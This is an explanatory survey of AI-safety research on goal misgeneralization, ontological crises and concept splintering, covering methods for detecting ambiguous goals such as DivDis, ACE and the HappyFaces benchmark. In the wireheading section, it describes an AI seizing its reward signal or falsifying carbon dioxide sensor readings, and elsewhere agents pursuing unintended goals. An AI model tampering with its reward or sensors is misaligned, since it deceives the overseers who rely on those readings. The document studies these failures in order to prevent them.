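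Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, treat goal misgeneralization as part of the broader problem of predicting, from an agent's whole training history, what it will pursue in new environments, intended or not. They trained agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they hadn't seen together. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both experiments separated colour from shape, so the ambiguity was of the same type, but the agents resolved it in opposite ways. How an agent resolves such an ambiguity depends on the agent and its training, so one can't predict it from the concept alone.

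### Ontological crisis

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is about agents that upgrade or replace their ontology, meaning their model of what the world consists of and how it behaves. A goal that refers to states or objects in the old ontology may not be well defined in the new one, so the agent has to translate the goal before it can plan. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms at all.

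De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new ontology to the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, which assigns a value to each old state, the new one is $U\circ\phi$, which translates a new state into old terms and then applies $U$. This has the same form as Armstrong's equation for a refactoring. De Blanc chooses the map by comparing the structure of the two models, looking for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make each model as good as possible at simulating the other, both in how states change when the agent acts and in what the agent would sense.

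De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best result from ten runs, the map matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and assigned the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc notes that one could argue it should stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected, but he thinks this stretches plausibility. So the agent had an ontological crisis without serious splintering, because only one translation was natural.

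$\phi$ covers the whole new model, whereas Armstrong's map $q$ covers only the part that corresponds to the old one. Every new state therefore gets a value under $\phi$, which can hide an ambiguity. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the middle square of the new corridor would have had a value of about 0.5. That could mean that the square is half as good as the goal, or that it is unclear whether the square counts as the goal. An agent ought to ask a question only in the second case.

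### Four cases

| Case | Distribution shift | Goal misgeneralization | Ontological crisis | Splintering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car repainted in a colour absent from training | Yes | No, if the system still treats it as a car | No | No: "still a car" is the one natural extension |
| White cats and black dogs, shown to a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs | Yes | Yes, on a definition that covers classifiers | No | Yes: "cat" could follow colour or species |
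| An agent that learned "go right" instead of "get the coin" | Yes, once the coin moves | Yes | No | Yes: the training rewards fit both |
| An agent whose classical physics gives way to quantum physics | Not necessarily | Not in itself | Yes, if its goal refers to classical objects | Only if the goal has no single natural translation |

The rows for the cats and the coin are the same in every column, because in both cases two features matched perfectly in training and new data separated them. But even in these cases, splintering can happen without goal misgeneralization. If the agent had learned to get the coin, its training rewards would have been just as ambiguous, and it would still have done what its designers wanted.

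Whether the classifier is an example of goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues would count it if it could quickly learn to sort by species. Langosco and colleagues limit their definition to reinforcement learning, partly because failures of capability are hard to separate from failures of goal in other systems. For example, a program that sorts cats from dogs by colour could be described as sorting well by colour or sorting badly by species.

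In the last case, the data may not shift. The world was always quantum, and the agent's instruments may keep producing the same kinds of readings while it finds a better theory to explain them. Armstrong and colleagues write in *CoinRun* that splintering between training and test environments results in a distribution shift. This is hard to accept, because the agent with new physics can have splintering without a shift, and in the cat example the shift causes the splintering.

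### Holtman's objection

Rohin Shah summarised Armstrong's 2020 post as a more formal way of looking at systems outside their training distribution. In his summary, a model splinters when a finer one replaces it, with a one-to-many map from the old environments to the new, as in Armstrong's example of a litre of gas. This describes refinement well but doesn't identify splintering, because a reward for room temperature stays intact in the gas example. In the cat example, each old picture still corresponds to exactly one picture in the new model, and the problem comes from new pictures that had no counterpart in the old one.

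Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the post, thought the link between splintering and out-of-distribution behaviour was weak. In his example, the cat and dog classifier has a fixed set of features, which are every possible picture of a certain size and the two labels. It learns to go by colour, and then someone shows it a white cat. The classifier is now outside its training distribution, but its features and probabilities haven't changed, so no refinement of its model caused the problem. Holtman suggested that splintering is something a learning system does to itself, unlike going out of distribution, which happens to it. Alternatively, one could say that splintering has two possible causes, new surroundings and certain updates to the model. He added that in many systems, from AIXI to most neural networks, the set of features never changes.

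Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might well apply to the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. One might keep a system from going out of distribution by improving its surroundings or having it detect when they change, whereas preventing it from splintering its own concepts would require changing the design of the learning system. He agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong said he was mostly interested in what the agent itself could do at that point, ideally without being switched off.

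Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a change of model. Armstrong's formalism includes the set of environments in the model, so adding white cats changes the model even if the features stay the same. By that standard, the label "cat" does splinter. But the classifier contains no list of the environments it covers. An observer decides that they include only black cats and white dogs, and the program is the same before and after it processes its first white cat.

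Holtman's distinction affects detection as well as prevention. Armstrong advises that an AI compare each new model with the model of its training environment. An AI that made this comparison only when it revised its own model would never make it for the white cat, since it wouldn't have revised anything. An AI that watched only for unusual inputs could miss the opposite case, where it reinterprets familiar readings under a new theory. The AI therefore needs to watch for both unusual inputs and revisions to its model, even if the remedies are the same.

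For prevention, Holtman suggests defining the reward only on features that every later model will keep, such as physical sensor readings and the commands the system sends to its motors. De Blanc considers a similar approach, since the possible sensory inputs stay the same when the ontology changes, but finds it unsatisfactory. Designers care about the world outside the agent, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. The AI whose reward depends on carbon dioxide sensors would never have an ontological crisis about the sensor readings, even after it learned to falsify them.

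### One continuum or several causes

Armstrong told AXRP that the repainted car and a change of ontology lie on one continuum. He said the car has "a trivial single extrapolation", while in extreme ontology changes it may be really unclear what to do. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that any concept could in principle flip its meaning once the Bitcoin blockchain is one block longer, and asked whether splintering was therefore always happening. Armstrong said it was, but that the number of useful and acceptable extrapolations doesn't keep growing.

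The 2020 definition is more useful than this loose usage because it excludes the car and the blockchain, where there is one natural way to extend the concept.

The continuum also conflates how much the model changes with how much the natural extensions of the concept disagree, though the two can vary separately. Relativity was a huge change of model, but it left energy with one clear successor. When SAD is written on a smiling face, the world has barely changed, but the two natural extensions of the training labels give opposite answers. This disagreement matters more than the size of the change for an AI deciding whether to be careful, and the size of the change predicts it poorly.

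Using one name for all these cases could still be useful if one remedy worked for all of them. Filan also asked whether work on a set of smiling faces would reveal much about extending a concept like legal equality. Armstrong answered that this was a practical question, and that if he already knew the answer, "we would have a decent theory for how to go about it."

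## Detecting that a concept is ambiguous, not merely that an input is new

An AI can't be careful about an ambiguous goal unless something alerts it to the ambiguity. Many existing tools flag unusual inputs, and it is tempting to use them here, but they test for a different property. A novelty detector tests whether an input $x$ is improbable under the training data. An ambiguity detector tests whether two hypotheses that both fit the training data disagree about $x$:

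$$\text{Novelty:}\quad p_{\text{train}}(x)<\tau$$

$$\text{Ambiguity:}\quad h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)\ \text{ for some } h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}^*$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the training distribution, $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, and $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of hypotheses under consideration that fit the training data. One commenter on Armstrong's 2020 formalism suggested that, in humans, surprise and confusion tend to accompany revising one's model of the world, while feeling torn tends to accompany a splintered goal.

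| | Hypotheses agree | Hypotheses disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts | A smiling face with HAPPY written on it | A smiling face with SAD written on it |
| Something new | A car in a colour absent from training | A program that prints "I am happy" forever |

The repainted car could set off a novelty detector even though it is clearly a car. The smiling face marked SAD is ambiguous, but a detector for unfamiliar parts would not flag it, because the training photographs contained many smiles and many instances of the word SAD.

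The combination is still new. Two hypotheses that match every training label can disagree only on inputs outside the training set, so ambiguity always involves a little novelty. But practical detectors use cruder measures of novelty, such as distance from the training examples, and by such a measure a new shade of paint might well count as stranger than a swapped word. A threshold low enough to catch the swapped word would then also flag many harmless oddities.

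### Uncertainty about the label

A third property, a classifier's uncertainty about which label to give, is easy to confuse with both of these. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that every hypothesis gives "happy" a probability of one half. That is uncertainty without ambiguity, because the hypotheses agree. Researchers separate the two with a standard formula, in which $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\Theta$ stands for the hypothesis, drawn at random from those in play:

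$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{within each hypothesis}}+\underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{between hypotheses}}$$

If two equally weighted hypotheses both assign "happy" a probability of one half on the blurred face, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it lies within the hypotheses. On the smiling face marked SAD, one hypothesis assigns "happy" a probability of one and the other assigns it zero. The average is still one half and the total is still one bit, but all of it comes from the difference between the hypotheses. This between-hypothesis term, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, is therefore a reasonable measure of ambiguity, provided that the relevant hypotheses are among those considered.

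Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that all such measures fail as novelty detectors, because uncertainty about an input's label is different from uncertainty about where the input came from. They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of over 60% of unfamiliar ones, because the classifiers were confident about them. The classifiers were also unusually uncertain about ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, even though these came from the training distribution.

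This criticism only partly applies to detecting ambiguity, since doubt about the label is closer to what an ambiguity detector should measure. A more worrying result in the paper comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained to sort aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they tried to detect pictures of dogs from the network's internal features, the detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. Training never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned the features that distinguish them. A network that sorts faces by their lettering may likewise not have learned to distinguish expressions, and then its output can't reveal that the expression suggests a different label.

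Li and colleagues also found that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grows. It should shrink when the data identify the right hypothesis. But if two features match on every labelled example, more examples of the same type don't favour either, and an ideal reasoner would stay just as uncertain between them.

### Why ordinary training hides the alternatives

Having several equally good hypotheses is a well-known problem in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. In applications including medical imaging and language processing, they found that predictors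 could behave very differently on specially designed tests even when their training runs differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (the number that determines a run's randomness).

They contrast this with cases where a misleading feature improves the training score. For example, one program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried information that the picture of the skin may not have contained, so one would expect every well-trained copy of the program to use them. When a training procedure is underspecified, the wrong feature offers no such advantage, and different runs may rely on different features.

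If networks trained with different seeds reliably learned different rules, detecting ambiguity would be easy. One could train several of them, known together as a deep ensemble, and look for inputs on which they disagree. The obstacle is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how extreme this bias can be. It used 50,000 images, each made by stacking a handwritten digit on a colour photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one always went with a truck, so either half was enough to classify an image.

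Four standard networks all reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs barely changed their outputs, but randomly replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs weren't too hard to learn, since one of the networks sorted cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles on their datasets, and these still relied exclusively on the simplest feature, so the members of such an ensemble would confidently agree on a zero above a truck.

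More recent work helps to explain why more data may not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to state, and then each of the $N$ labels costs some extra bits, $D(p)$ on average, depending on how imperfectly the rule predicts it. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total:

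$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

A simple rule wins at first because it is cheap to state. A complex rule that predicts better takes over once

$$N>\frac{L(\text{complex})-L(\text{simple})}{D(\text{simple})-D(\text{complex})}$$

Suppose the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per label. The learner then switches to it after 10,000 examples. But if the two rules match on every labelled example, the complex one saves nothing and the learner never switches. In splintering, the features often match this closely, so collecting more labelled data of the same type won't make the learner switch.

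Marty and colleagues report that real networks, trained on coloured digits with added watermarks, moved between features as the theory predicts. The theory is an idealisation, though, and simplicity isn't the only influence on which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, on digits that carry a misleading pixel. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent, concentrated on whichever feature was more dominant, which helped while the pixel was faint and hurt once it was bright. The newer one, Muon, learned both features at the same time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked digits and photographs and reports a method for finding networks that use the photograph. So the bias seems to be a property of the usual training methods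 rather than of neural networks in general.

Ordinary ensembles don't always agree either. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort digits into three groups, using colours that predicted the group, and then showed them zeros, which weren't in the training data. When whole images were coloured and the correlation between colour and group was strong enough, the networks disagreed almost completely, each with near-full confidence. But when the cue was a single coloured pixel that always indicated the correct group, they began to agree again. Wimmer and colleagues warn that an ensemble may show no conflict if every member has learned the same shortcut. Their test used a new digit rather than a familiar digit in the wrong colour, so the disagreement isn't direct evidence that such an ensemble would detect ambiguity.

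A plausible way to reconcile these results is that chance determines which rule a run learns when the rules are about equally simple, but every run learns the same rule when one is clearly simpler. An ordinary ensemble would then sometimes detect the ambiguity in the first case and almost always miss it in the second.

Modern practice probably makes this worse. Developers often adapt one large pre-trained model instead of training several from scratch, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models adapted from the same original tend to be too alike for an ensemble to help much. Using separate starting points may not be enough either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process nodes and the links between them, and found that ensemble members with different internal weights computed nearly the same function. Their predictions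 still agreed when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. A July 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, lists as an open question whether anyone can counteract this loss of disagreement in large models without the prohibitive computation that full ensembles require.

An ambiguity detector therefore needs hypotheses that somebody has deliberately made different, and it needs some way to decide which differences are worth considering.

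### How unlabelled data show which features matter

Armstrong explained the second requirement on AXRP with images that each contain two handwritten digits, one above the other. A zero above a zero has the label "zero", and a one above a one has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero is also enough to classify every image, and so is its upper right curve. Each piece of each digit is a usable feature, so hundreds of hypotheses fit the labels.

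Adding some unlabelled images with a zero above a one or a one above a zero effectively reduces the hundreds of hypotheses to two. On each of these images, all the hypotheses about pieces of the top digit still give the same label, and all those about the bottom digit give a different one.

Different unlabelled images would have given different groups. If some of them joined the left half of a zero to the right half of a one in the top position, "top digit" would itself divide into left and right. The pair that people notice, top and bottom, therefore comes from the unlabelled images, which show which features vary separately and which stay together, and not from the labelled images alone. A more capable AI could get this information from a world model that predicts which combinations can occur. Armstrong said this was obvious once he saw it, but that he had never thought of it that way until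 his company worked on image classification.

The company also tested the idea on a problem from a famous and probably untrue story. In the story, the Pentagon trained a network in the 1980s to spot tanks hidden among trees, but the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, and the network learned the colour of the sky. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* (Leask, Armstrong and Gorman) recreated the problem with pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. A classifier trained on these pictures separated them perfectly but failed on unlabelled pictures where brightness was less closely correlated with the presence of tanks.

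Their algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to find a second hypothesis. They ranked the pictures by how strongly the two hypotheses disagreed, and say that the two most extreme ones were enough to show what each hypothesis had picked up. This is ambiguity detection in the strict sense, since an ordinary picture of a tank in dim light stands out only because brightness and the presence of a tank now give opposite answers. The demonstration is weak evidence, though, because the post shows only small samples of pictures and gives no error rates. A reader who asked for technical details was told that a paper would follow.

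### Checking new models against the training model

The unlabelled pictures helped because the algorithm could find both brightness and tanks in them. An AI may also learn of a feature that neither it nor its trainers noticed during training. Armstrong advises comparing each new model with a model of the training environment, rather than with the AI's latest goal. This comparison also detects when the AI has learned of such a feature.

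In the factory with rubes and bleggs, the feature discovered late was what the objects contain. Once the AI has checked its training records, "contains palladium" and "red" are two hypotheses that fit the old labels. The AI should flag the vanadium rubes because the two hypotheses imply different labels for them. A novelty detector built on the original features would have missed these rubes, because they are red, smooth, cubic and dark, and so ordinary on all of those features.

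Features that never varied in training are more troublesome. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones sees no robots in training, so "happy" and "happy and human" both fit its examples. Armstrong considered guarding against this by scoring each situation $e$ by $\log Q(e)$, the logarithm of its probability under the training model, so that an AI would avoid worlds unlike those it trained in. This score measures novelty, and he judged it almost certainly too restrictive. If time is a feature, everything that happens after training is unprecedented. He suggested exempting some features, such as time, but then somebody has to decide which ones are harmless.

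The same comparison could test people's explanations of what a program does. Suppose its designers think it recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They collect examples of that pattern, without training the program on them, and confirm that the pattern matches the program's answers in the training environment. If a doctored photograph later makes the program answer "gibbon" while the pattern is still present, the explanation has splintered because it no longer matches the program's behaviour, and the program can flag this.

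### When a reward signal parts from what it measures

Armstrong also applies the method to wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to measure. He imagines a sorting AI with ten features. Five describe an object's actual properties, such as colour and shape, and five describe what the AI's detectors report about it. The detectors work during training, so the two sets always match, and the goal "make my detectors report rubes" fits the training data as well as "produce rubes". Once the AI's model includes situations in which a report can be false, the two goals are no longer equivalent. The AI can then recognise possible wireheading and ask for guidance, or follow a rule against it.

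Looking for unusual inputs would not catch the AI that falsifies its carbon dioxide readings, since it would presumably choose readings that look like those of a clean atmosphere. But the AI's model represents the atmosphere and the sensor as separate things, which reveals the problem. In principle, the problem can be detected before any tampering happens, because the AI only has to predict that the two could differ.

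But the goals may not fit the data equally well. As Armstrong told AXRP, wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data, because the data consist of the signal. If a detector misread even a few objects in training, "produce rubes" fits the data with a few errors, while "make my detectors report rubes" fits perfectly. A strict test would discard the intended goal and find no ambiguity, so an ambiguity detector has to keep hypotheses that fit slightly less well than the best one. Armstrong believes that the intended goal would fit almost as well. An AI with a good model of the world and videos of happy people could easily consider the hypothesis that the videos are about actual people, but would find it hard to connect them with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

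### Limits of detection

An ambiguity detector can fail by considering too many hypotheses or too few. If the hypotheses are unrestricted, every new input is ambiguous, because some hypothesis fits the training data but makes an exception for that input alone, like the reward that counted every red object except the new rube. The detector then flags anything that wasn't in the training set. If only one hypothesis remains, which is roughly what simplicity bias leaves, the detector never flags anything as ambiguous.

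In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on the first danger by applying his blockchain objection to his own bank balance. Perhaps Filan wants the balance to be high, or perhaps he wants it to be high only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Armstrong replied that if nothing relevant has changed, the AI should ignore the second possibility, just as people ignore such flips when they predict the weather or anything else. If Filan had been saying that he meant to get rid of his money on a certain date, the AI should take that seriously as evidence for a flip. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing which changes are relevant. Armstrong conceded that people use their own judgement for that, so an AI needs some of the same judgement before its detector is useful.

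A detector that learns from unlabelled data also can't find a split that the data don't contain. Suppose the top and bottom digits differ in one image in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 unlabelled images then has about a 37% chance of containing no such image, in which case the two features look like one. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network to recognise "none of the above", using keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network was good at rejecting bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A powerful AI can also create combinations that no past data could have included, so it would have to rely mostly on its world model.

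Commenting on the formalism, Koen Holtman told Armstrong that machine learning already has many measures of uncertainty. He wrote that they are great for suppressing all sorts of failures, but that anyone who expects them to catch every unknown before it does harm will be disappointed. He asked how optimistic Armstrong was. Armstrong answered that he was thinking more about how to automate the way an AI moves through these situations. Detection would be one part of that, and would be a matter of degree.

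Treating ambiguity as a matter of degree helps with ambiguities that the AI has noticed. The AI can ignore a single furred rube but become very cautious when its hypotheses disagree about something it could mass-produce. This approach helps much less with Holtman's unknowns. If the right alternative is missing from the AI's hypotheses, the AI may measure no ambiguity and treat the case as ordinary.

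## Producing several candidate concepts from the same labels

An AI can't choose the intended concept if it isn't among its candidates, so Armstrong puts more emphasis on generating the right candidate than on picking it out. If the AI has the right candidate, one answer from a human may be enough to identify it, and the AI can hedge between candidates if it never gets an answer.

Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more videos of happy people. The second goal fits the training better, but Armstrong thinks the AI would be safer if it also considered the first goal and pursued both.

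### Happy people and videos of happy people

Hedging works only if the AI generates "make people happy" as a candidate goal. Armstrong conjectures, but has not proved, that for an AI with a good world model, this goal ranks close behind the video goal. He told AXRP that concept extrapolation could therefore solve part of symbol grounding, the problem of connecting a symbol or signal to what it stands for in the world. Designers could rule out the video goal fairly easily, and the next candidate would be roughly what they wanted. They could specify human happiness with examples instead of a long, fragile definition.

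Armstrong limits this to a world that doesn't change too much. If the intended goal ranks lower than he expects, designers would have to compensate with more training data, which will never be perfect.

One objection to the conjecture is that a detailed world model allows exponentially many hypotheses, so the weight on any particular one, including "make people happy", could be tiny. One reply is that "make people happy" also has exponentially many variants, and their combined weight is what counts. This reply works if the extra details are irrelevant, such as the colour of people's clothes, but much less well if they matter, such as whether people are free or even awake, because nobody wanted most of the added variants. The conjecture therefore depends on how an AI's world model divides up the possibilities, and no experiment has yet tested it on the scale of a detailed world model. Existing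 algorithms attempt the far easier task of taking a classifier whose labels fit two or a few features and trying to produce a separate classifier for each feature.

### Pushing classifiers towards different inputs

Classifiers that start from different random seeds often learn the same simple rule, so something in the training has to push them apart. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did this with a penalty on classifiers that respond to the same parts of the input. They trained a collection of small classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ side by side to minimise

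$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h^k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h^k)$$

$\mathcal{R}(g_i)$ is the classifier's error on the labelled examples, and $h^k$ is the classifiers' input, a description of the $k$-th example. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h^k)$ shows how the classifier's top score would change if each part of that description changed slightly. If two classifiers are sensitive to the same parts in the same way, the product of their gradients is large. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for this similarity.

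The penalty applies only at the training examples, but it affects predictions elsewhere. Close to a training example, a classifier's output is roughly its output at that example plus the gradient times the change in input. The labels force all the classifiers to give the same output at the example, so if their gradients differ, their predictions separate as the input moves away from it.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a colour photograph. All four parts matched the label in training. Ordinary networks used only the digit and did no better than chance (50%) when only another part was informative. With 16 models and the penalty, the best model for each part scored 96.6% on digits, 72.1% on house numbers, 64.6% on clothing and 58.4% on photographs. The same kind of network could reach 99.7%, 89.7%,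 77.4% and 68.7%, respectively, when only that part matched the labels. The penalty therefore uncovered features that ordinary training ignores, though only weakly for the photographs.

This method needs no unlabelled data, which is convenient but also a weakness. One classifier could use the left half of a digit and another the right half. Their gradients would hardly overlap, so the penalty would treat them as different, even though a person would say that both identify the digit. Determining which differences matter requires further information, such as unlabelled images.

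### Making the answers independent

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used unlabelled data for this purpose. In one of their motivating cases, many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show a thin drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then fail on patients who haven't been treated yet.

Their method, DivDis, trains a network with one shared body and several heads. A head is a final layer that produces its own answer. Every head has to fit the labels, and each pair of heads should give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled examples. The full objective is

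$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled data, and $\hat y_i$ is its answer on an unlabelled example. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. The optional last term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't reach zero mutual information by giving the same answer to every example.

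Four unlabelled images from the happy-and-sad example are enough to show how this works. Suppose that both heads begin by reading the text.

| Unlabelled image | Head A | Head B at first | Head B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPY on a smiling face | happy | happy | happy |
| HAPPY on an unsmiling face | happy | happy | sad |
| SAD on a smiling face | sad | sad | happy |
| SAD on an unsmiling face | sad | sad | sad |

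At first, head B's answer can be predicted exactly from head A's, so the two share one bit of mutual information. Once head B follows the expression, head A's answer gives no information about head B's, and the mutual information is zero. Text and expression are the only pair of concepts that fits the labels on these four images and reaches zero. For example, if one head outputs "happy" when either sign is present and the other only when both are, they share about 0.12 bits. Always contradicting head A wouldn't lower the loss either, because head B's answers would still be fully predictable, and the labels already fix the answers on the first and last images.

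In a simple test with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues saw both heads first learn much the same function, then learn different ones while continuing to fit the labels.

Choosing a head afterwards takes few or no new labels. DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. On images made of a digit and a photograph, one label was enough. A person can also choose without any new labels by looking at which part of a training image each head relies on.

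Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a harder set of images in which birds are pasted onto photographs of land or water. They kept only the training images that showed waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis scored 82.4%, an ordinary ensemble scored 34.8%, and their own implementation of the gradient penalty scored 33.4%. DivDis with four extra labels also did better than two ways of retraining a single model with 128. In a more realistic test, finding tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no labels, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best competing method.

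The weakness of DivDis is that it assumes the concepts are independent on the unlabelled data. Text and expression are independent if they disagree on half of the images and both answers are equally common. If they disagree on only 10%, heads that track them perfectly still have about 0.53 bits of mutual information. The heads can lower the loss further by disagreeing on more images, so training pushes them away from the two concepts they should learn.

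### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI built its HappyFaces benchmark around this weakness. In the labelled images, the text always matches the facial expression. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of text and expression, and the mix rate is the share of them in which the two conflict. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the text and one for the expression, without being told which unlabelled images are mismatched. The company then tests both classifiers on equal numbers of each combination.

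*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* sets two targets. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right. The second is the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%. Low mix rates matter because an AI should ideally notice a conflict before mismatched cases are common. The company eventually aims to do this from a single image, or even from an image the AI only predicts.

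A score of 0.75 on this benchmark is easy to reach. Text and expression match in half of the test images, so a pair of classifiers that gets this half right and guesses on the other half will score 0.75. Two classifiers that both classify by the text will also score 0.75, since one gets every image right and the other gets half.

Aligned AI had the best published scores, with 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 across mix rates from 0 to 30%. These are about 70% and 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score of 1. The average is better than it looks because it includes a mix rate of zero, where the unlabelled images contain no conflict to learn from. Aligned AI also plotted DivDis against two versions of its own method, one of them tuned for low mix rates, and reported that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. But Aligned AI's algorithm was unpublished, and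 it had designed the benchmark for conditions in which DivDis is weak.

A hackathon on human-age data followed in 2023. When a reader first proposed a hackathon, the discussion turned to how to stop participants from cropping the images to show one classifier only the face and the other only the text. Aligned AI replied that it would ask them not to, because they would be supplying their own knowledge of what the features are. Koen Holtman pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want it to contain as much of that knowledge as possible. Both points are right, but a high score on HappyFaces therefore measures only what an algorithm can find without such help.

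The pictures of tanks and forests were a less artificial case because they did not have the answer written across them. Leask and colleagues report that their algorithm's second classifier correctly sorted the unlabelled pictures by whether they contained a tank. They also note that the unlabelled pictures made it possible to find the second hypothesis and showed that the first had been about brightness.

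### Selective disagreement

Aligned AI used a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") in a game-playing agent before publishing the details. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and describes it as patent pending. ACE makes heads disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree the most, and leaves the rest alone. It doesn't require the heads to be independent over the whole unlabelled set.

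With two heads and two possible answers, 0 and 1, there are two ways to disagree. ACE adds this loss to the ordinary error on the labelled data:

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\big]$$

The two heads are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $\ell(y\mid x,\theta)$ is the penalty for a head that gives answer $y$ too little probability. $T_{01}$ contains the $k_{01}$ unlabelled examples on which $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ currently look most likely to answer 0 and 1, in that order. $T_{10}$ is defined the same way with the two answers swapped.

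Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled faces and the designers assume that text and expression conflict on at least 10% of them. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Both heads learn from the labelled faces.
2. For each unlabelled face, ACE multiplies the probability that head 1 says "sad" by the probability that head 2 says "happy". It does the same the other way round.
3. It picks the 50 faces with the highest product for each type of disagreement.
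4. It treats those disagreements as if they were correct labels and trains the heads on them.

The heads may disagree only slightly at first. For example, one head may be a little less confident than the other about a smiling face marked SAD. ACE increases that difference, which helps the heads pick out similar faces in the next round. The number of selected faces starts at zero and grows during training, so that the heads don't have to disagree about many images before they have learned a sensible basis for disagreeing.

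The 10% is a lower bound on the mix rate, and needing only a lower bound is the main advantage over earlier methods. If text and expression actually conflict on 30% of the faces, and both kinds of disagreement are common enough, heads that track text and expression perfectly will have 50 clear examples of each kind and a loss of zero. Daniels and colleagues prove this, along with what DivDis requires and what D-BAT requires. D-BAT is another method, which penalises heads wherever they agree on the unlabelled data.

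| Method | What it asks of the unlabelled examples | When the true concepts reach the lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
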